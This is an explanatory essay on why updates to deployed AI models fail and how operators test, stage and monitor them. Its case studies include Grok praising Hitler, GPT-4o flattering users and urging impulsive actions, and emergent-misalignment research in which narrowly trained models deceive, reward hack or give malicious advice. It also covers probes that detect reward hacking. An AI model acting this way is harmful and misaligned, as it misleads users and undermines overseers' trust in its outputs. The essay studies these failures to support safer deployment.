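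Those measures did not prevent the worst of the three incidents. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before Grok received a post, and the update added obsolete instructions to what Grok read. Grok went on to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the behaviour on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI therefore disabled it at about 3 PM, at least three hours after staff noticed the behaviour.

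xAI found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two would look harmless in most reviews. In a thread full of hate speech, though, they led Grok to continue in the same vein. xAI deleted the obsolete code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Someone reading the prompt file beforehand would presumably have missed the problem, because a program inserted the old lines later.

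xAI's explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact noted that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not blame that line, but it was active at the same time as the instructions the company did blame, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the antisemitic posts. After the posts, xAI removed such permissions from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found one in the prompt of Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July.

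Within a week xAI was patching Grok 4 as well. In an explanation on 15 July, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI said that when Grok 4 was asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The meme was still online after the fault that produced it had ended, and rolling back Grok could not remove it. xAI added instructions for the model to form its own view and not to trust outside sources about its identity. It later added "even when asked" to the instruction not to search, which suggests that the first wording was incomplete.

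Prompt edits also have a limit. On 12 July, after several hours of trying to fix Grok's politics by editing its prompt, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next model to do better. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that X was again investigating racist replies in March 2026, but does not establish which layer was at fault.

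### Three changes to Claude Code

Someone bypassed review at xAI in May, but all three harmful changes behind Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026 went through Anthropic's normal process. Anthropic's account of that decline is the most detailed of its kind.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change. Anthropic had misjudged which users would prefer, speed or capability, and they complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see and change, but most people still left it at medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision and set the default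 to high for most models and to a still higher level for the new Opus 4.7.

The second fault, the bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, began on 26 March with an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Anthropic caches a conversation's processed text so that the model does not have to reprocess it at each message. The cached text is gone after an hour without activity, so dropping old reasoning at that point would leave less to reprocess. But the bug dropped all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Each request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

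The bug got past the code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the original code changes. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company released a fix on 10 April.

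Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open when reading this and estimated spending more time in them than in fresh sessions. One developer's habits don't show how common idle sessions are, but testers who treat a common way of working as rare will miss faults that affect many users.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. The company released the line alongside the new model on 16 April, after internal tests found nothing wrong. Engineers found the 3% drop later, in broader evaluations where they removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. The drop affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

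It attributes the damage to this line "in combination with other prompt changes", which makes testing harder. Ablating a 50-line prompt one line at a time takes 50 runs, plus a run of the full prompt for comparison. If either of two lines is enough to cause the same fault, removing one at a time leaves the fault in place. Testing every pair would take another 1,225 runs (50 × 49 / 2) for each model.

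The three changes were also hard to tell apart because each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This broadly fits Anthropic's explanation, although the company has not confirmed every detail. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after the announced reversal, and a complaint that Anthropic should tell customers whenever the prompt changes.

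Anthropic has since tightened its rules. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to ablate individual lines. New tools make prompt edits easier to review. Instructions meant for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable gets a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More of the company's staff will also use the exact version that customers have. These rules address the faults of that spring fairly directly, but they slow down corrections that used to be quick.

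### A reward for goblins

Retraining can fix faults that a prompt cannot, but gives less control over what else changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows a harmless example through several generations of models. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

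The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company thinks the habit reinforced itself because some of the model's own answers became examples for later fine-tuning.

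OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees noticed mentions of goblins in its test version for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the company added a line to the prompt to suppress them. Using a prompt was sensible because the fault was stylistic, several older versions shared it, and the proper repair had to wait for another round of training.

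### When narrow training has broad effects

Researchers have produced far worse side effects on purpose. In 2025 they found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers about other subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the early experiments. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from zero. For instance, when a user said they were tired of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%.

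In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's implied intent made the difference. Stopping the training early was not a simple fix, because the model's skill at the narrow task and its broader misbehaviour did not develop at the same pace.

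Part of the reason may be how models represent such behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier findings that separately trained models have similar activation patterns associated with misalignment, and that altering these patterns changes the models' behaviour. If one pattern contributes to many kinds of bad answer, training that strengthens it for one purpose will also strengthen it for others. This explanation is still disputed, and other explanations are the intent implied by the data or the training process itself.

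Betley and colleagues found the effect clearest in the most capable models of the time. That pattern did not hold in the largest recent comparison, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models with published weights on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. For each kind, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

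shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 10% of answers before training and 55% afterwards, the shift would be 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. The average shift was highest for Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and lowest for the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001). Qwen3.8's near-zero result is hard to interpret because the training method may have had less effect on its unusual internal structure. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

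For an operator, the separate scores matter more than the ranking. Gemma-4-31B looked nearly immune on average, yet its deception score shifted by 0.425. Most earlier studies measured misalignment as a single rate on a short list of questions. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged zero on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. An operator that checks a retrained model with one general score could miss a serious regression.

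Ordinary retraining doesn't have to cause any of this. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero. The danger comes from unnoticed bad examples and from rewards that a model can earn by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the second case and found that models that learned to exploit flaws in their tasks during reinforcement learning became more misaligned elsewhere. Closing the loopholes reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the cheating, much as training on insecure code had been harmless when the user requested it. Training the models on invented documents to implant a belief that should have had the same protective effect did not work, even though tests suggested that the models had absorbed the belief.

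Damage can also enter through the reward model, the automated rater used in training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow harmful training reversed a reward model's preferences in other subjects while its general ability held up. A developer that used such a rater would pass the fault on to every model trained with it, and testing the rater's general ability would not reveal the fault.

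Repairs made after a model becomes misaligned have been partial or hard to judge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none that reduced the broad damage while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, they could partly predict from the model's activations before the training which questions would draw misaligned answers, which might help developers choose what to test.

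*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how stable the effect is. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour as the training data changed. A developer that adds a few hundred good examples and sees the problem vanish may therefore have changed only something superficial.

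### Edited facts and their neighbours

If the problem is one wrong or outdated fact, knowledge editing aims to correct it without retraining the whole model. Methods such as MEMIT treat certain layers as a kind of lookup table, in which the internal pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. They calculate a small change to the weights so that the same pattern retrieves the new fact.

But changing one fact can require changing related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of the US president changing from Biden to Trump, where the first lady must also change but the capital and the currency must stay the same. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), a model edited to make Carol the father of Alice still names Rose as Alice's mother, although by the example's family logic the mother should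 now be Carol's spouse, Mary. ChainEdit uses logical rules to work out such consequences and edits them together with the original fact.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the standard tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how three methods did on 100 edits about well-known subjects:

| What the model should get right after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
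|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| The profession of Prince's sibling, now the new person's | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Prince's mother, who should not change | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The newer methods worked when a question used another name for the subject, but all three failed every time a question described the subject instead of naming it. The edit probably depends on an internal pattern that the name produces and the description does not. These results are from 2025, and later methods may do better, but they show how an edited model can give the new answer to a direct question and then the old one when the subject is only described. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes edits that also disturb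 apparently unrelated facts because the model represents them in similar ways, and it offers a quick way to predict which facts are at risk.

If a model only lacks a current fact, the operator can usually put it in the system prompt or let the model search for it. The model may still reason badly from the new information, but the operator can correct the prompt in minutes without changing the weights.

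### Removed knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or information that would help someone make biological weapons. The developer divides examples into those the model should forget and those it should retain. In the simplest method, the developer reverses the usual training on the examples to forget, which makes the model less likely to produce that text, and trains normally on the examples to retain, to preserve the model's other knowledge.

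Unlearning can look complete and still be undone by further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from models with several methods and then trained them further. After 1,600 examples (200 steps of eight), nearly all the lost performance had returned. With the older methods, even training on Wikipedia text restored it. The new method, K-FADE, was more resistant to training on Wikipedia but not to training on documents about related subjects. An operator that changes its model every few weeks could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident, during an update unrelated to biology.

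*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed knowledge can return because existing methods mainly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changing the minor components instead kept substantially more of the knowledge from returning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than earlier methods, though not as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data. Good scores immediately after removal don't reliably predict resistance to relearning. In August, *BLADE* (2026) reported a combined score of 0.970 for the best of eight methods on one test and 0.828 for the runner-up, but both deteriorated when the model trained on the removed material again.

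K-FADE produces a fixed adjustment to the weights, so the developer can repeat the removal by adding the adjustment again after each round of training, including training that customers request through its service. This takes little compute, but the developer has to test for the removed knowledge every time, because the earlier test was run on different weights. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain their own copy, and the developer cannot reapply the adjustment to it.

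## Releasing a change in stages

Some faults appear only in live use, however carefully an operator tests a change. A staged release limits how many people these faults affect by giving the change to a small group first. Engineers call this group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

### The sequence

The operator first freezes the new version, called the candidate, by fixing its exact weights, system prompt, settings and software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that modify themselves, but most of it suits any change. It recommends recording a hash of the candidate, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files do. If the candidate is altered during the trial, it is no longer the version that passed the audit, so it should normally start again from the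 beginning.

The operator then runs the candidate and the current version on the same tests, and gives the candidate to its own staff. Staff use is informative only if staff have the version that customers will get. Anthropic's staff did not always have that version before the Claude Code faults. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests a shadow deployment, in which the candidate answers real requests and the operator records the answers without acting on them. This shows how the candidate handles real requests but not how people respond to its answers.

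Next comes the canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back at once if quality or user satisfaction falls. For a product like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 5% would be 25 million people, so a large operator should start with much less. A plan for a service with 1 million requests an hour might look like this:

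| Stage | Share of traffic | Shortest stay | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | None outside the company | 2 days | A serious failure that staff can reproduce |
| Canary | 1% | 24 hours | Crashes, or a doubling of harmful responses |
| Wider trial | 10% | 7 days | Task success down by 3 points, or a new kind of complaint |
| Everyone | 100% | 2 weeks of close watching | Any of the above |

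The last two columns matter most, and the operator should fill them in before the release starts, because people who have spent weeks on an update can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also calls for naming who has the authority to stop the canary, and for recording how much traffic the candidate received, what alerts it raised and the reason for any rollback.

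A soak period is the minimum time a change stays at a stage, even if everything looks fine. Some faults depend on elapsed time rather than the number of requests. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a 24-hour canary that starts on a Tuesday won't test the change on weekend users.

Rolling back restores the old configuration, but it can't unsend an email or return a payment. Limiting an agent's share of traffic may be enough if it only summarises documents. An agent that can spend money or delete files also needs narrower permissions during the canary, and the operator needs a way to reverse or compensate for what it does.

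### Comparing two live versions

In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the current version or the candidate and runs both at the same time. A news event or a holiday then affects both groups, so any difference between them is due to the change or to chance. Assigning users instead of individual requests keeps each conversation on one version.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on such tests mostly concerns ordinary software, measured by things like engagement and system performance. Researchers have given little formal attention to releasing a retrained model while its inputs are changing. The model may have learned from the same distorted data that prompted the retraining, so it can seem to suit this week's traffic but do badly on next month's.

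The operator also has to know how many responses to compare. For two independent groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate under the current version and p₂ is the rate under the candidate. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, meaning the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five.

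Suppose the operator wants to detect a drop in task success from 70% to 67%. Then n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03², or about 3,760 graded tasks per version. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, so detecting a drop to 68.5% takes about 14,900 per version.

The operator needs far more graded responses to detect a rare harm, about 235,000 per version if the harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The 1% canary in the table would produce that many in just under 24 hours, but five experts grading 100 each a day would need 470 working days. The operator therefore has to use an automated grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the flagged rates become about 11 and 12 in 10,000, and the number needed rises to about 1.8 million per version. Responses from the same user also tend to resemble each other, which raises the number further.

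Even with a perfect grader, the candidate will have given about 47 harmful responses by the end of this test, compared with 24 from the current version. Staging doesn't avoid this harm, because the test detects the problem by counting harmful responses. It reduces the harm done while people work out what to do. If the operator takes 24 hours to decide and repair, a full release on this service produces 2,400 extra harmful responses in that time and a 1% canary produces 24.

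With a small canary, though, a fault that no automatic measure covers can go unnoticed until a later stage, because 1% of traffic produces only about 1% of the complaints that a full release would.

Operators also tend to look at the results before the test is over. Someone who checks a test at the 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points, and acts on the first significant result, will get a false alarm about 14% of the time. Using a stricter threshold at each check corrects this. It probably makes sense to be quick to halt a release and slow to widen it, since a false halt causes only some delay.

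Before the release, the operator can get more from fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a statistical test from 1947 that ignores every task on which the versions agree and asks whether the disagreements go mostly against the new one. If the versions disagree on a share f of tasks, and the operator wants to detect a difference d, the number of tasks is roughly:

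n = 7.85 × f / d²

If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, which Kübler and colleagues give as typical for a model compressed to run faster, detecting the three-point fall takes about 870 tasks instead of 3,760 per version. Retraining probably changes more answers than compression does, and at 30% disagreement the test needs about 2,600 tasks. Tasks on which the versions almost never differ can be dropped, which cut one large benchmark nearly in half while keeping most of the useful tasks. Comparing both versions on the same tasks works in fixed tests, replay and shadow deployment, but not in an ordinary A/B test, which sends each request to only one version.

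### Customers who stay on an old version

A company that builds on another company's model can run its own staged release if it controls when the model changes. Version pinning gives it some of this control. The company's software requests an exact dated version instead of the latest one, and the company moves to a new version when its own tests pass.

*Test Before You Deploy* describes such tests for a programming assistant. The customer lists its essential requirements, groups its tests by risk, and sets a separate threshold for each group. For example, it might require a 95% pass rate on database code, correct formatting every time, and no security violations. A person reviews any candidate that misses a threshold, whatever its average score.

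Pinning lasts only until the developer retires the version, and it doesn't freeze the serving software, as Facchini's changed results from GPT-4.1 suggest. In the small trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the servers, but ordinary randomness could also explain the different results. They were also using the web interface, which doesn't show the exact version number. A customer that stays on an old version also keeps its faults, including any the developer has since fixed.

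### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

OpenAI followed much of this sequence in April 2025 and still released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

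The combined model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including most of those for behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and no hands-on tester flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its managers decided to release the model because of the good test results, despite the unease of a few experts.

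OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff then watched early use for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

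A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery at the time. More users would only have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A slower rollout might have helped. OpenAI went from the first users to everyone in about a day, and the problem became clear two days later. Holding the update at 5% of users over the weekend would have spared the other 95%, provided that the smaller group had complained enough for OpenAI to notice.

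Willison thought the biggest miss was letting the tests and the A/B results overrule the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most good updates, letting every concern block a release would stop most releases. A reasonable compromise is to hold the update while someone turns the concern into a test. It would have taken little effort to check for sycophancy by running the old and new versions on a few dozen conversations in which the user is plainly wrong.

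Before the April update, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then changed its rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could also block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The company had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

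### Urgent fixes and the CrowdStrike crash

An operator that pushes out a correction on a Sunday night can't run a two-day canary release first, because the existing fault does harm while the correction waits. People are therefore tempted to skip the stages for changes they have made in a hurry.

The security company CrowdStrike had built this exception into its ordinary procedure. Its Falcon software looks for attacks from inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent out information about new attack methods separately, in small data files that did not go through the same stages. It released these files quickly to keep up with attackers.

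On 19 July 2024, a new CrowdStrike file made Falcon check a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. More than 8 million machines went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch had existed since February. Every test and every earlier file had a "match anything" entry in the 21st position, so Falcon had never tried to read the missing piece. The program that checked new files was written as if all 21 pieces would be there. Several earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, but that didn't show that a file using the 21st entry would be safe.

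The crash was immediate and obvious, so even a very short first stage would have revealed it. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced canary tests and releases to successively wider groups, with a waiting time between them. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive such files.

The company described the file as configuration data, not code. A chatbot's system prompt and a filter's list of blocked phrases are also configuration data, and changes to them need staging just as much.

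Whether an urgent fix should wait comes down to two quantities. Staging is worth the delay if

q × D > h × t

where q is the chance that the fix contains a new fault that the stage would catch, D is the damage that fault would do if everyone received it, h is the harm per hour from the existing fault, and t is the number of hours that staging adds. Suppose the existing fault spoils 10,000 responses an hour and a short canary takes six hours, so that waiting costs about 60,000. A bad fix that spoiled 100,000 responses an hour for a day would cost 2.4 million. The canary is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fix exceeds 2.5%. If the existing fault were ten times worse, the chance would have to exceed 25%, and most operators would be right to send the fix straight out.

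The operator can often avoid the choice by returning to the previous version, which has already been through every stage, and testing the repair afterwards. This is another reason to keep the old version loaded and ready to run. OpenAI's rollback took a day even though the older model still existed.

### Medical changes approved in advance

The operators in these cases set their own stages and could shorten them. For some products, the law requires a check before a change is released. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device, so the maker doesn't need new permission for each change in the plan.

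The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker must set the acceptance criteria before it has a candidate update. If it releases an update that fails these criteria or departs from the plan, the device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

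*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from chest scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients, and some of its staff took part in the study. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. The new version identified 44.6% of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the result met the margin comfortably. The old version stays in use for patients with no lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

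A ten-point margin is loose for a test that finds only 41% of cases. Given the uncertainty in these results, an update that measured four points worse would probably have stayed within the margin too. If a maker reuses the same patients for every update, it may choose versions that happen to suit those patients.

Few makers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues for wider use because reviewing each update separately could keep improvements from patients. But the approach depends on knowing what will change and what counts as a right answer. A maker can plan for retraining on new scans, but OpenAI had no acceptance test for sycophancy even on the day of release, so it could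 hardly have written one into a plan a year earlier.

### When a change makes a new system

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* (European Commission) exempts systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

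CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard it is to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. An employer that extends a hiring tool to internal promotions, feeds it new kinds of data and adds video analysis has probably made one. It is less clear whether a change counts if the employer only lowers the cut-off score, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. In another example, a hospital's system for estimating surgical risk receives a planned update that makes it more accurate. Two other systems use its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm. Nobody has changed those two systems, but they may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers tested them.

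The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under separate rules. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, the original developer's later changes never create a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* objects that small changes can matter a great deal. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious would have used far less computing power than the threshold.

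The Act may also discourage staged release. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE notes that an A/B test with live users might therefore count as placing the new version on the market. The Act provides a regulated route for such trials of high-risk systems, but apparently not for general-purpose models. If a trial on 1% of users brings the same obligations as a full release, operators have less reason to start with a trial. Regulators still have time to settle this for high-risk systems, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for these systems until late 2027 or 2028.

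All such rules can prolong harm when they delay a repair. If a fault spoils 10,000 responses an hour, it will spoil 14.4 million during a 60-day review of the correction. The advance approvals in both systems are least useful for unexpected faults, where they are most needed, because nobody will have included the repair in the plan. One answer is to let operators switch off a feature or return to an approved version immediately, and to require the wait only for changes that add something new.

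### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a different kind of waiting period. He is concerned that if AI models help build their successors, each generation could arrive before anyone understands the last. A company that had trained a much more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the period. Companies could still repair public products during the wait, because the restriction covers only research that makes later models more capable.

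Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version, which is about as long as outside testers already get before a release. Sixty days would allow a full audit, some repairs and a second look. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work.

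Critics have mostly complained that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Both estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are.

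In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, while Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He considers even six weeks a lot to give up, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone risks losing its lead to one that doesn't, so Amodei wants the longer period set in law.

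## Monitoring live use and finding the cause of a fault

Some faults get through every test and release stage, and the operator has to find them in live use. Staff can read only a tiny fraction of what a popular service produces, so they need automatic monitors to select what they read. Once they confirm a fault, they still have to work out which of many recent changes caused it.

### From cheap checks to people

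An operator can arrange its monitors in layers, starting with checks that cost almost nothing and can therefore run on every conversation. Simple ones count errors and refusals, look for answers in the wrong format, or notice when an agent uses a tool it seldom needs. A developer, which has the weights, can also use a probe. This is a small classifier that works on the activations the model produces anyway. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples with and without some behaviour, then choose weights w and a constant b so that the score

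score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

is high for examples with the behaviour and low for the rest. The probe flags any conversation that scores above a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating at its task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

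A language model then reads each flagged conversation in full and judges it against written instructions. It should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because the cheap checks catch only the problems their designers anticipated. At one cent per conversation, reading all 10 million conversations in a day would cost $100,000, while reading 10,000 flagged ones and 1% of the rest would cost about $1,100.

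An investigating agent examines the cases that still look serious. It can check server logs, changed files and other sessions as well as the conversation, and gather the evidence in one place. People then decide whether the fault is real and what to do about it.

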